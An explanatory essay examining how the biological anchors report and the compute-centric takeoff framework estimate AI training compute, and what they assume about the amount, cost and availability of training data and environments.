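# What the biological anchors report and the compute-centric takeoff framework assumed about training data

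## How a forecast in units of computation works, and where data enters

The biological anchors report and the compute-centric takeoff framework, both from the early 2020s, each start from an estimate of how much computation it takes to train a very capable AI system and use it to forecast a date or a duration. Both came out of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on reducing risks from AI. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in machine learning, wrote in 2022 that the results of the biological anchors report were already informing work on AI governance. Besides computation, training requires something for the system to learn from, such as text, recordings or practice in a simulated world, and a developer who can pay for the computers may still lack this material.

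Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, wrote the biological anchors report. Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, put it before readers of the forum LessWrong on 18 September 2020, with a request not to share it widely because its conclusions did not reflect the organisation's institutional view. By transformative AI she meant AI that would speed up economic growth about tenfold, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Her question was when a developer could first afford the computation to train a single model with that effect. The answer is a probability distribution. On Epoch AI's summary it reaches 10% in 2031, 50% in 2052 and roughly 78% by 2100, and Cotra rounded the median to 2050. Other summaries give 2053 or 2055, a difference that hardly matters in a distribution this wide. (A centre in the 2050s looks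 late today. A retrospective on the forecast, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, rejects it as no longer plausible.)

Tom Davidson's compute-centric takeoff framework, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, extends Cotra's model to estimate how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable and that organisations could manage the change within a year if they prioritised it. Davidson estimated the value of the 20% milestone at about $10 trillion a year. His simulations gave a median of 2.9 years between the two milestones, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5.

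### From a quantity to a date

Cotra and Davidson both count in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. The totals are so large that they are usually written in powers of ten, where 1e25 means a one followed by 25 zeros. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. To predict when a system could be trained, a forecaster estimates the training compute it would require, projects how much compute a developer could afford in each future year, and finds the year when the affordable amount passes the required amount.

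Estimating the requirement is the hard part because nobody has trained such a system. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and derived six estimates from it, the "anchors" of the title. At the low end, she counted the computation a child's brain performs while growing up and, after adjustments, got a median of about 1e28 FLOP. At the high end, she counted the computation performed by nervous systems over the whole course of evolution and got about 1e41 FLOP. She gave most of the weight in her forecast to the other four estimates, which start from the brain's processing speed and then estimate how much data a model running at about that speed would need for training. These compute estimates therefore depend on an estimate of data.

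How much computation developers can afford is easier to forecast, because forecasters can extend existing trends. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves every two and a half years, that algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025 until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

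The date can be estimated with a rough calculation that ignores the ceilings Cotra put on these trends and doesn't depend on where the data comes from. Cotra put computation at about 1e17 FLOP per dollar in 2020, which becomes 4e17 by 2025 after the price halves twice. If the largest training run that year costs a billion dollars, it uses 4e26 FLOP. The three trends together multiply the affordable amount by ten roughly every two and a half years. The lowest of Cotra's three estimates for a brain-sized neural network has a median of 1e31 FLOP, which is 25,000 times as much as the 2025 run, and the affordable amount reaches it around 2036. A requirement ten times larger would delay the date by another two and a half years.

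Davidson used the same pieces to estimate how long it would take to get from AI able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI able to perform all of them. He guessed that the second takes about 10,000 times as much training compute as the first, measured in what he calls effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms. In his central scenario, the two requirements are 1e32 and 1e36 FLOP, both in terms of 2020 algorithms. To cross that gap, the largest training run must grow by four orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. With rising human investment alone, it grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so the crossing takes about eight years. His full simulation adds feedback, in which AI that does part of the work in research and the wider economy speeds up what remains. The crossing then takes about five years in the central scenario, and the median falls to about three when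 the inputs are drawn at random from their plausible ranges.

Epoch AI gives a practical reason for basing forecasts on computation: researchers can count FLOP, while "data" and "algorithms" have no standard unit. It also gives reasons to think that compute is the scarcest input. Many algorithms of the deep learning era are decades old and became competitive only once researchers had more compute, and since about 2010 the compute in training runs has grown by a factor of billions while algorithmic efficiency grew about 44-fold. These are good reasons to rank compute above algorithms, but not above data, which neither comparison includes. Epoch AI also cites the regular gains that developers have seen from scaling up, but those gains come from runs for which somebody had already found enough data.

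### What a FLOP figure leaves open

A neural network contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In training, a computer feeds the network an example, measures the error in its output, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model the examples are text, which developers cut into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. A common approximation ties these quantities together:

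training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The factor of six comes from two steps. When the network processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP. Working back through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as much computation, which adds four more. The approximation holds up well on real models. Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens, and six times the product is about 2.5e24 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure. In designs that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, only that fraction counts.

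A budget of 1e25 FLOP is enough to train a model with 1e12 parameters on about 1.7e12 tokens, or a model with 1e11 parameters on about 1.7e13 tokens. Both runs use about the same amount of computation, but the second uses ten times as much text. Cotra equated the 300 billion tokens used to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 with about 3,000 years of human reading. At that rate, the smaller dataset is about 17,000 years of reading and the larger is about 170,000.

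A FLOP total therefore implies a dataset size only when combined with a rule for how much data a model of a given size should get. Cotra used a formula in which the data grows with the number of parameters. A different rule can change the dataset tenfold without changing the total. A smaller ambiguity arises because the approximation counts every token processed, so training on the same text four times counts its tokens four times.

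Training data can come from environments as well as from existing text. A training environment is a simulated or real setting in which a model generates its own experience by acting and receiving a score. Cotra's examples are computer games. AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft, trained on the equivalent of 400,000 years of play, and OpenAI's DOTA system trained on about 7,000 years, compared with a few years for a human professional. In an environment, experience is the quantity that matters, and the developer has to build a setting that produces useful experience in bulk.

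### Requirement, cost and availability

Three questions about data are easy to confuse: how much data a training run of a given size needs (the data requirement), what that data costs, and whether anyone can obtain the right kind of data by a given date (data availability).

An example that Cotra used for another purpose shows the difference between data requirements, costs and availability. She sketched how a developer might automate customer service calls by training a language model on text from the internet, training it further on transcripts of recorded calls, and then improving it with ratings from customers or human overseers. The requirement is the number of transcripts and ratings the model needs. The costs are the price of the recordings and the wages of the people who rate the answers. Availability depends on whether enough companies have kept recordings and would provide them.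 A developer could know the requirement to within a few percent and still have no idea whether enough recordings are available.

With StarCraft, the three are nearly the same, because copies of the game can run in parallel and more experience requires little beyond more computation. Tasks whose results take months or years to appear are at the opposite end. Cotra considered training in which each attempt lasts several years of the model's own time, and observed that running such attempts at human speed would take too long. The developer would have to run the model much faster than real time and rely on human interaction for only a tiny share of the data. A larger budget would not obviously help, because human overseers would still work at human speed.

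A compute forecast includes the amount of data that training requires, because the number of examples is one of the factors in the FLOP total. But the total can be accurate even if the forecaster never considered the data's cost or availability. Cotra's and Davidson's spending projections cover computation and have no separate budget line for data. When Cotra listed jobs that fairly ordinary training methods might automate, she claimed only that a large enough model would learn the job from an amount of data in line with existing training runs. She added that training some of the models might not be economically or logistically feasible at the time.

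Karnofsky was blunter about what this leaves out in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of Cotra's report for lay readers. He wrote that the method assumes computing power is the bottleneck, so transformative AI would probably follow once somebody could pay for the computation. But a developer also has to arrange the training so that the system gets a huge number of "tries" at the key task, and Karnofsky allowed that this might prove "prohibitively difficult". He still thought the forecast was more likely to be too late than too early, mainly because he expected researchers to find cheaper methods than brute-force training.

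### The later of two dates

If training a system needs both the computation and the data, the system cannot arrive until the second of them is in place. Write T(compute) for the date at which the computation becomes affordable and T(data) for the date at which suitable data is available at a bearable cost. Then, with everything else ready:

T(arrival) = the later of T(compute) and T(data)

The forecast from a compute-only model is T(compute), which is correct if the data is available by then. If the data comes ten years later, the forecast is ten years too early. Leaving data out can never make the forecast too late. The data-sufficiency assumption is therefore that T(data) is no later than T(compute).

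Because both dates are uncertain, requiring both computation and data can lower the chance of arrival by a given year. Suppose the computation has a 50% chance of being affordable by 2052 and the data has an 80% chance of being available by then. If the two are independent, the chance of having both by 2052 is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, and the median arrival date moves past 2052. The chance stays at 50% only if the data is always ready when the computation is. A forecaster who thinks the data will probably be ready in time should therefore still shift the distribution somewhat later.

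Cotra accepted the general point in an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, where she described the date when the computation becomes affordable as a proxy for the date of arrival. She said arrival might come later because of bottlenecks in data and environments, or sooner because several specialised models, perhaps with some hand-written programming, could transform the economy before any single model could. She judged the uncertainty from considerations outside her forecasting model to be considerable, but smaller than the uncertainty within it, where the training requirement alone spans about 22 orders of magnitude. That comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't show which way the median should move, and a late T(data) can only move it later.

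The formula's weakness is that it assumes a fixed training method. Developers can sometimes substitute one input for the other, by training a larger model on less text or by spending computation on simulated experience. Each method has its own dates for when enough computation and enough data become available, and arrival comes when any one method has both. Data can therefore be too scarce for the method that needs the least computation but sufficient for another. A defender of a compute-only forecast can use this to argue that a data shortage would increase the computation required and delay arrival by a few years at most. But some tasks may have no substitute for real experience, in which case extra computation would not make up for the missing data.

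Davidson forecasts the interval between two milestones, and a lack of data could delay either one. Leaving data out of a takeoff model can therefore make the forecast too fast or too slow, depending on which tasks have to wait for data. Suppose computation alone would bring the 20% milestone in 2040 and the 100% milestone in 2043. If the data for the full range of tasks is not available until 2048, takeoff lasts eight years instead of three. If only the data for the first 20% of tasks is late, and arrives in 2042, takeoff lasts one year. In his simulation, though, a late start would also delay the automation that speeds up the rest, so the second milestone would probably come later as well.

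## How the 2020 report calculates the data a model needs

Cotra calculated a data requirement for four of her six anchors and used it as a factor in the FLOP total. Those four anchors have 75% of the weight in her forecast, the other two have 15%, and she reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six are too low. To find how much data the forecast implies, a reader has to divide the FLOP total by the other factors.

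### The formula

Cotra wrote the training requirement as a product:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

A model with P parameters needs K × P^α data points, where the constants K and α (alpha) set how fast that number grows with the size of the model. H is the length of one data point, and F is the computation the model performs per unit of length.

The unit of length is the subjective second, which Epoch AI defines as the time in which a model processes as much data as a human would in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a subjective second for a language model is the time it takes to process three or four words, however long that takes. A model that does a thousand times as much computation per second as the brain, but also processes text a thousand times as fast as a person reads, does the same amount of computation per subjective second as the brain.

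H is the effective horizon length, Cotra's term for how much data, in subjective seconds, a model must process before it is clear whether a small change to the model helped or hurt. If a model reads a sentence and then answers a true-or-false question about it, the horizon might be the length of the sentence. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* explains the idea through feedback loops. Someone balancing a pole on their hand learns in under a second whether a movement helped, while someone running a company may wait months or years to learn whether a decision did, so the two horizons could differ by up to eight orders of magnitude.

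The report calculates the data requirement, in subjective seconds of experience, by multiplying the number of data points by the horizon, H. If feedback takes twice as long to arrive, the model therefore needs twice as much experience.

### An example: learning an unfamiliar video game

Cotra applied the formula to a model that could learn a new video game as quickly as a person does. People need several hours of play to get good at an unfamiliar game, and she set the horizon at one subjective hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds. She assumed a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with at least 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, because mice can learn complex behaviours and the evidence for smaller animals is more ambiguous. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, she estimated that training would take 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million at 1e17 FLOP per dollar. She thought it was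 no surprise that nobody had spent that much to demonstrate a skill with so little commercial value.

The calculation as printed does not give that answer. It has 1e11, the model's FLOP per subjective second, in the place where the number of parameters belongs:

3,600 × 1e11 × 1,700 × (1e11)^0.8 ≈ 4e26 FLOP

That run would cost about $4 billion. With 3e9 parameters the result is the published one, give or take rounding:

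3,600 × 1e11 × 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8 ≈ 2.3e25 FLOP

So the printed input is a slip and the $200 million stands.

A model with 3 billion parameters needs about 65 billion data points, each an hour long, which adds up to about 7.4 million years of play. AlphaStar trained on 400,000 years of play, all of it StarCraft, but a model that has to become good at learning new games needs new games to train on. If every data point required a different game, the developer would have to find or build 65 billion of them. Reusing games or generating them automatically would reduce the number that have to be designed separately, perhaps enormously. The $200 million cost would be the same either way because it covers only the computation.

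### What the constants rest on

With an exponent of 0.8, a model ten times as large needs about 6.3 times as many data points. The number of data points per parameter therefore falls as models grow, from about 11 for a model with 1e11 parameters to about 2 for one with 3e14.

Cotra called this relation an empirically derived scaling law, meaning a regular pattern in how the data needs of existing models rise with their size. Epoch AI describes its basis as a mixture of machine learning theory and empirical considerations. Neither helps much with the main difficulty, which is how far the pattern must be extrapolated. GPT-3, a very large model for 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and the model in Cotra's central case has about 1,700 times as many. She assumed the pattern would continue over that range because she saw no compelling reason for the data needs of a transformative model to grow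 more slowly than those of current ones.

The constants don't match GPT-3's own training especially well. For 175 billion parameters they give 1.7e12 data points, and OpenAI trained the model on 3e11 tokens. Even if every single token counts as a data point, the formula gives nearly six times as much data as OpenAI used. The mismatch could mean that the constants are too high or that OpenAI used too little text. (The AI laboratory DeepMind later argued that models of that generation had too little, and that data should grow in direct proportion to parameters.)

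Cotra gave both K and α probability distributions. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* noted that her range for the growth of data was broad, with substantial probability on exponents of 1 or more. When Cotra released the draft, she warned that many of the inputs were uncertain.

The exponent affects the data requirement much less than the horizon does. If the requirement for a model with 1e11 parameters is held fixed, raising the exponent from 0.8 to 0.9 slightly more than doubles the requirement at 3e14 parameters. Changing the horizon can change the requirement by a factor of a billion.

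### The requirement for a brain-sized model

Cotra based F for a transformative model on an estimate that the human brain performs about 1e15 FLOP per second. She multiplied this by ten to allow for designs less efficient than the brain, which gave a central value of 1e16 FLOP per subjective second.

To convert F into a number of parameters, she estimated how many FLOP a model performs per parameter per subjective second. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter for each input. A model working at human speed might process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second, a range she based on how often synapses fire, how fast people speak and read, and how quickly they react. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, which implies a model with between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. She settled on a distribution centred on 3e14, slightly below the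 number of synapses in the brain.

Data influenced that choice. Cotra expected researchers to get as much computation as they could out of each parameter, because a model with fewer parameters needs less data, and this made her favour the lower end of the range. The formula then gives:

1,700 × (3e14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5e14 data points

She equated GPT-3's 300 billion tokens with about 100 billion subjective seconds, or three tokens per subjective second. Her central values then imply that a model needs about 2e15 tokens if each data point lasts one subjective second, nearly 7,000 times as many as GPT-3. If each lasts 32 subjective seconds, the model needs about 6e16 tokens, or 200,000 times as many as GPT-3. These totals count every token processed, including repeats.

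One check on Cotra's formula is the usual approximation for language models, six FLOP per parameter per token. With 3e14 parameters and 2e15 tokens, the approximation gives 3.6e30 FLOP, which is within a factor of two of the 6.5e30 from Cotra's formula at a one-second horizon.

With a horizon of one year, the data would no longer be mainly text, so tokens stop being a sensible unit. The model would need 6.5e14 year-long attempts, or 650 trillion subjective years. Epoch AI estimates that about 100 billion people have ever lived. If each had lived for 32 years, their combined experience would be about a two-hundredth of what the model would need.

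### Short, medium and long horizons

The horizon was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. She considered every value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, and split this range into three categories, each covering three orders of magnitude. She treated every order of magnitude within a category as equally likely. All three categories use the same model and therefore the same number of data points. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* explains that they differ in how much computation it takes to process each data point.

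| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of H | 1 second to 17 minutes | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 1.7 weeks to 32 years |
| Median H | 32 seconds | 8.8 hours | 1 year |
| Weight in the forecast | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| Published median FLOP | 1e31 | 3e34 | 1e38 |
| FLOP from central values | 2e32 | 2e35 | 2e38 |
| Experience from central values | 660 million years | 650 billion years | 650 trillion years |

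All the times are subjective, and the last two rows are arithmetic from the formula. Cotra's text gives 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long category, but only a lower end of a million seconds, or about 1.7 weeks, fits her stated median of a year, and Epoch AI uses that figure too. (Epoch AI's summary also swaps the weights of the short and long categories. The weights here are the ones that agree with Cotra's running totals.)

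The central values give FLOP totals about 20 times the published medians for short horizons, 7 times for medium and 2 times for long. This need not be an error, because Cotra's medians come from simulations in which every input varies over a distribution. Multiplying the medians of uncertain quantities does not generally give the median of their product, especially when some of the distributions are lopsided and one of the quantities is an exponent. The constants 1,700 and 0.8 come from her video-game example and may not be the exact centres of the distributions she used. The published figures are also rough. They rise about 3,000-fold from one category to the next, although the median horizon rises 1,000-fold, and Epoch AI gives 1e32 for the short category and 1e37 for the long one.

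A second way to estimate the data doesn't use the constants. Dividing the published short-horizon median of 1e31 FLOP by 1e16 FLOP per subjective second gives 1e15 subjective seconds, or 3e15 tokens. This estimate is also approximate because it divides one median by another. The short-horizon forecast can therefore reasonably be read as requiring between 3e15 and 6e16 tokens, and even the low figure is 10,000 times GPT-3's training text.

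Short-horizon data is data for which the quality of an answer can be judged within minutes, such as web pages, computer code, call transcripts or a simulated factory task. Early examples of its use include two code-completion services, TabNine, which trained on about two million files of code, and Microsoft's IntelliCode Compose, which trained on about 1.2 billion lines.

A medium-horizon data point is a task that takes hours or days and ends in a result somebody can score. Cotra's example was a venture capitalist who studies an unfamiliar company and decides whether to invest, and she saw similar self-contained episodes in law, medicine, consulting and computer security. To train a model on such tasks, the developer would need a way for it to attempt them and find out how it did, not just text that describes them.

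For long horizons, Cotra imagined many copies of a model competing and cooperating in rich simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years. A model might instead spend subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel before a human overseer judged the result.

### Why the horizon might be long, and how it might be shortened

Cotra's argument for long horizons starts from the observation that machines need much more practice than people to learn a skill. She argued that a single model could transform the economy only if it learned new skills about as efficiently as people do, and she doubted that researchers could write a learning procedure that good by hand. She thought they would have to use ordinary training to produce a model with its own, better way of learning, an approach called meta-learning. Animals' ability to learn evolved in a similar way, through selection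 over generations that each lasted months or years. As a first guess, then, a model might need months or years of experience to show whether a small change had made it a better learner.

She also listed reasons why the effective horizon might be much shorter, and several replace one kind of data with another. Human overseers can reward behaviour that they expect to bring benefits later, much as adults praise children for brushing their teeth. A model can imitate records of experts at work. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning, chain many steps together to reach a hard decision, and then train the model to reach that decision directly. These methods reduce the number of year-long attempts but require ratings, expert records or well-chosen reasoning problems. The amounts might be modest. For example, if a small model can learn to predict people's ratings, it can score a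 much larger model's work as often as needed.

Some skills may carry over from short tasks to long ones. A large model trained on arithmetic with increasingly long numbers might learn the general rules and then handle numbers of any length. In other cases, a weakness over long periods may not matter. A game of DOTA lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's system played well with a horizon of about two minutes because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

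Real training would probably mix short and long data points, and their average length, the effective horizon, depends heavily on the proportions. If 1% of the data points last a year, the effective horizon is at least 3.65 days, however short the others are. Cotra also modeled a mix in which a fraction q of the data points has the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder has the next shortest, and so on from one second up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 4.4 years with q = 0.2 and 15 minutes with q = 0.8.

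An average horizon of 15 minutes can hide a very large need for experience lasting decades. The arithmetic reproduces both of the report's results if each horizon is ten times the one before and the longest gets all the remaining data points. With q = 0.8, only about one data point in two million lasts 32 years, but these supply more than half of all the subjective time. A brain-sized model with 6.5e14 data points would still need more than 300 million of them. Someone who knows only the average therefore cannot tell whether a collection of text would be enough.

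Cotra's weights reflect a guess about how much these methods can shorten horizons. She gave short horizons 20%, partly because several researchers had told her that learning to predict what comes next might make up most of the training. She gave medium horizons 30%, the most of any anchor, because she found it highly plausible that the methods could shorten a horizon of many months by two or three orders of magnitude. The long-horizon estimate, at 15%, was her "naive default", which cautiously assumes no shortcut. She expected researchers to be better able to reduce horizons to minutes by 2030 or 2040, and she acknowledged that a more accurate model would move weight towards short horizons over time. Because her model did not do this, it may overstate the data requirement for later decades.

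### The genome anchor

The genome anchor keeps the formula but changes the number of parameters. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information and still produces a brain, so Cotra considered a model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes, about 7.5e8. She kept the central value of 1e16 FLOP per subjective second and assumed horizons of 1 to 32 years, averaging about five. The anchor's published median is 3e33 FLOP, and its weight is 10%.

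With only about 7.5e8 parameters, the formula gives about 2e10 data points. At five subjective years each, they add up to roughly 100 billion years, several thousand times less than the 650 trillion in the long-horizon case. The extrapolation is also safer because networks of that size already existed in 2020.

Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact model. Each parameter would have to do millions of operations per subjective second, far more than in an ordinary network, and training might then need more data per parameter than the scaling law suggests. She found it more plausible that the network would be of ordinary size and that the genome indicates only how many of its data points must be long-horizon. Most of the data could then be short-horizon, and the number of long-horizon data points needed would be in the billions instead of the hundreds of trillions.

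Her main evidence against the anchor comes from the video-game example. The mouse genome is about the same size as ours, so if the genome sets the data requirement, a mouse-like model that learns new games should be cheap to train. She estimated the cost at $2.25 million and took the absence of such models as substantial evidence. But she assumed about one data point per parameter, and her own scaling law gives about 28 for a model of that size, which raises the cost to about $77 million. She had used a price of $200 million to explain why nobody had trained the ordinary version, so the absence of a $77 million version is much weaker evidence.

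### The lifetime and evolution anchors

For the lifetime and evolution anchors, Cotra estimated the total FLOP directly and specified neither a model size nor a dataset.

The lifetime anchor assumes that a brain performs 1e15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds (about 32 years), or 1e24 FLOP in total. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, mainly because machines had needed far more experience than people. This gave a median of 1e27 FLOP. The median rose to 1e28 after she ruled out or marked down amounts of computation that companies could already afford, reasoning that one of them would have built a transformative model if so little were enough. She gave the anchor a weight of 5%.

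At 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, a total of 1e27 FLOP covers 1e11 subjective seconds. Even if each data point lasts only one second, that is only 1e11 data points, about as many as GPT-3 read. According to the scaling law, a model with 1e15 parameters needs 1.7e15 data points, 17,000 times as many. Cotra noticed this conflict and wrote that the anchor could still be right if a much smaller model with a horizon of a few seconds were enough, or if researchers found a way for a large model to learn from vastly less data than current trends suggest. She thought both unlikely, which is part of why she gave this anchor a low weight.

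For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated that about 1e21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, performing about 10,000 FLOP per second. That totals 1e25 FLOP per second, or 1e41 FLOP over the roughly 1e16 seconds since the first neurons evolved. Cotra gave this anchor a 10% weight.

Many combinations of model size and data would use up that total. Cotra mentioned a very large model with data in line with current trends, a smaller model with much more data, and a model that grows during training as animal brains did over evolutionary time. With 1e41 FLOP, a model that uses 1e18 FLOP per subjective second could train on about 3e15 years of experience, and one that uses 1e16 could train on a hundred times as much.

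The total also covers only the computation in the animals' nervous systems. It leaves out the environment that supplied all their experience, which a developer who wanted to repeat the process would have to simulate. In her discussion of horizons, Cotra expected that running an environment would take substantially less computation than running the model inside it. If so, the omission hardly affects the FLOP total, but somebody would still have to design the environment.

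## Where the 2020 report states that data will be available

Cotra stated that she was assuming data would be available. In Part 3 of the report, where she estimates the training requirement, she twice makes a claim about computation conditional on this assumption. Part 4, where she turns the requirement into dates, has a section headed "What if training data or environments will be a bottleneck?" But her forecast doesn't include a probability that data will be unavailable.

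### A condition in the argument about meta-learning

Cotra's first statement about data availability comes in her discussion of meta-learning, on which researchers had made little progress by 2020. She knew of no strong demonstration of a model learning something that would take a person more than a few minutes, such as a new video game. GPT-3 could pick up tasks from a few examples, but a person could understand most of these tasks from the description and finish them in under a minute. Her explanation, "assuming that training data is not a bottleneck", was that the models had been too small, the horizons too short, or both.

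The condition excludes a third explanation for failure, that nobody had assembled the training tasks. A laboratory with enough computers but only fifty games to train on might also have failed.

Cotra used the absence of certain systems as evidence about how much computation they require. For instance, her main evidence against the genome anchor was that nobody had trained a model that learns new games. If the obstacle was a shortage of games, the lack of such a model is weak evidence against the anchor.

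The same doubt applies to the compute requirements that she ruled out (up to AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP) or judged less likely (up to 1e27) because companies could already afford them. This step removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. But a company that could afford the computation and lacked the data would also have failed to produce transformative AI. If companies lacked the data in 2020, some of the removed probability should go back to the low requirements.

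If the compute requirement is fixed, leaving out data can only make a forecast too early. Here, though, leaving out data may have raised the estimated requirement, which would make the forecast later. The effect is probably small, because the two anchors together have only a quarter of the weight and lost only part of their distributions.

### Where the long tasks would come from

Text and code for short-horizon training already existed in bulk in 2020, but tasks that last for months or years and end in a score did not. The medium and long horizons together have 45% of the weight in the forecast, and Cotra described several ways developers might create the training experience for them.

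The possibility Cotra found most salient was self-play among copies of a model in simulated worlds. As the copies improve, each faces more capable opponents, so the problems get harder without anybody designing harder ones. Cotra compared this to human evolution, in which people who were slightly cleverer than their neighbours could win allies and defeat rivals. She cited an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simple world and developed strategies and counter-strategies that nobody had taught them. The experiment shows that competition can generate new problems inside a fixed world, but it was very small, as she said, and is weak evidence about episodes that last for years. Self-play also supplies only the opponents, so someone would still have to build the "wide variety of rich and complex simulated environments" that Cotra wanted.

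Her alternative was to keep ordinary tasks, such as writing code or text, and have a human overseer judge the result only after a few subjective years of work, which might take perhaps a few hours of real time. With the central values for a brain-sized model, training takes about 6.5e14 attempts. Judging each for one minute would take 1.2 billion years of continuous work, so nearly all the attempts would need automatic scoring.

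A small model that predicts human ratings could do the scoring. For imitation, a model that learns to distinguish the trainee's behaviour from an expert's could play the same role. Cotra noted that a modest amount of human data would be enough if judging the work takes many fewer parameters than doing it. This condition is plausible for a customer service call, where a listener can tell a good answer from a bad one, but less obvious for a five-year research programme, which even experts may struggle to judge before the results are in.

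Developers could also break a long decision into a chain of short reasoning steps, then train the model to reach the same decision directly. DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaZero and MuZero work similarly, searching through many possible moves and then training the network to match the result of the search. The rules of a game determine who won, but in business or science the developer still needs some way to check that the long chain ended in a good decision.

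Some long-range skills might also require very few long examples. In Cotra's artificial example, a model controls a complicated body and receives a reward only if it moves left for 10,000 steps. The model can learn the hard part, moving at all, from short attempts. It needs long attempts to learn to keep going left, but only a few, because there is little to learn. She was unsure how closely real tasks resemble this example.

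For other tasks, the model may need to act only at the start, and the consequences then unfold without it. Cotra pointed out that this would save computation if simulating the environment takes little computation. But if the consequences unfold in the real world, the developer still has to wait for them, so the data would arrive no sooner even though the effective horizon in the FLOP formula would be short.

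Cotra expected that exploiting these possibilities fully would take "a lot of infrastructure and know-how", so she looked to 2030 or 2040 for horizons of a few minutes. This is the closest Part 3 comes to dating the availability of data, and she attached no probability to it. She also considered that some important long-horizon skills might stay out of reach at an affordable amount of data and computation. People might then make up for the model's weaknesses, and the combination might still be valuable enough to count as transformative. This fallback is reasonable, but it replaces the single model whose cost she had estimated with a model plus a human workforce.

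### The missing environment term

In Part 4, Cotra addressed bottlenecks in data and environments. She acknowledged that all the anchors rest on the implicit assumption that nearly all the computation in training goes into running the model, and very little into running its environment. Her formula therefore has no term for the environment.

Cotra gave different reasons for different kinds of data. For text, code, images, audio and video, the "environment" is a stored file that takes negligible computation to read. Some abstract mathematical environments might also take very little computation to run and still be rich enough to support extremely intelligent agents. She thought training of this kind would probably be enough for a transformative model, but was not confident.

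She was less sure about rich simulated worlds, with complex physics or other creatures. As she understood it, game-playing models in 2020 used roughly as much computation as the games they played. But those models were far from perfect play, so a larger model could keep improving in the same game, and the game's share of the total computation would fall. She saw no reason why the computation needed to run environments would have to grow faster than the computation needed to run models. If a task required several intelligent agents, they could all be copies of the model in training.

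Adding the missing term shows how much depends on this. If an environment uses E FLOP for each subjective second of experience, the formula becomes:

training FLOP = (F + E) × H × K × P^α

If running the environment takes as much computation as running the model, the total doubles. On Cotra's trends, affordable computation grows tenfold every two and a half years, so doubling the total delays the forecast date by about nine months. If the environment takes a hundred times as much computation as the model, the delay is five years. A nine-month error is negligible in a forecast this uncertain, and Cotra's comparison with video games makes a five-year error look unlikely for most of the anchors.

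But her reasons for leaving out E do not show that suitable environments will exist. A simulated company might run on a laptop, but somebody has to write a simulation realistic enough that what a model learns in it applies to real companies.

### The objection about evolution

Omitting this term is hardest to defend for the evolution anchor, whose 1e41 FLOP covers only animals' nervous systems. Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, objected that anyone who reran evolution would also have to simulate the world around the animals to compute what the animals saw and felt. Likewise, a program that plays Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its neural network.

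How much this adds depends on how detailed the world has to be. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) collected the published estimates in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. Sempere's additions range from 5e27 FLOP to at least 4e29, which is negligible next to Cotra's 1e41. At the other extreme, the blogger meanderingmoose estimated 1e60 for simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules. Ege Erdil got 1e45 by converting the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun into computation at the theoretical limit of efficiency. When Ahuja and Schmidt replaced that limit with the efficiency of a human brain or body, they got 6e40 and 2e40 respectively, slightly below Cotra's figure.

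Sempere's lowest figure averages 5e11 FLOP per second over the whole of evolution, roughly what a home computer uses to run Minecraft. One such world would hardly be enough for the 1e21 animals that Cotra assumed were alive at any time. A defender of her estimate considered a more generous 4e24 FLOP per second for the environment, which adds 40% to the total. Each ten-metre square of the Earth's surface then gets about 1e12 FLOP per second, roughly one high-end graphics card, which might be enough. But if simulating each animal's surroundings takes even 1e11 FLOP per second, the total rises to 1e48 FLOP, ten million times Cotra's figure. Most of those animals are tiny worms, so the total depends largely on how much detail a worm's surroundings require.

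Critics of the anchor also pointed out that the other anchors can rely on training data like today's, which takes little computation to run, while rerunning evolution sounds much more demanding. The reply was that using more computation in total doesn't require using a larger share of it to run the environment. Training might consist of fairly simple games played for a very long time, with nearly all the computation still going into the model.

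This reply can preserve the 1e41 figure, but it weakens the reason for believing it. The anchor is persuasive because evolution did produce intelligence, and did so in the real world. Nobody knows whether simple games would do the same, however long they ran. Ahuja and Schmidt ran into this problem when they spent about 15 hours trying to work out the least detailed world that could produce intelligent life. They gave up partly because the result would have depended on speculation about what might be enough, whereas the anchor was meant to start from what evolution actually took.

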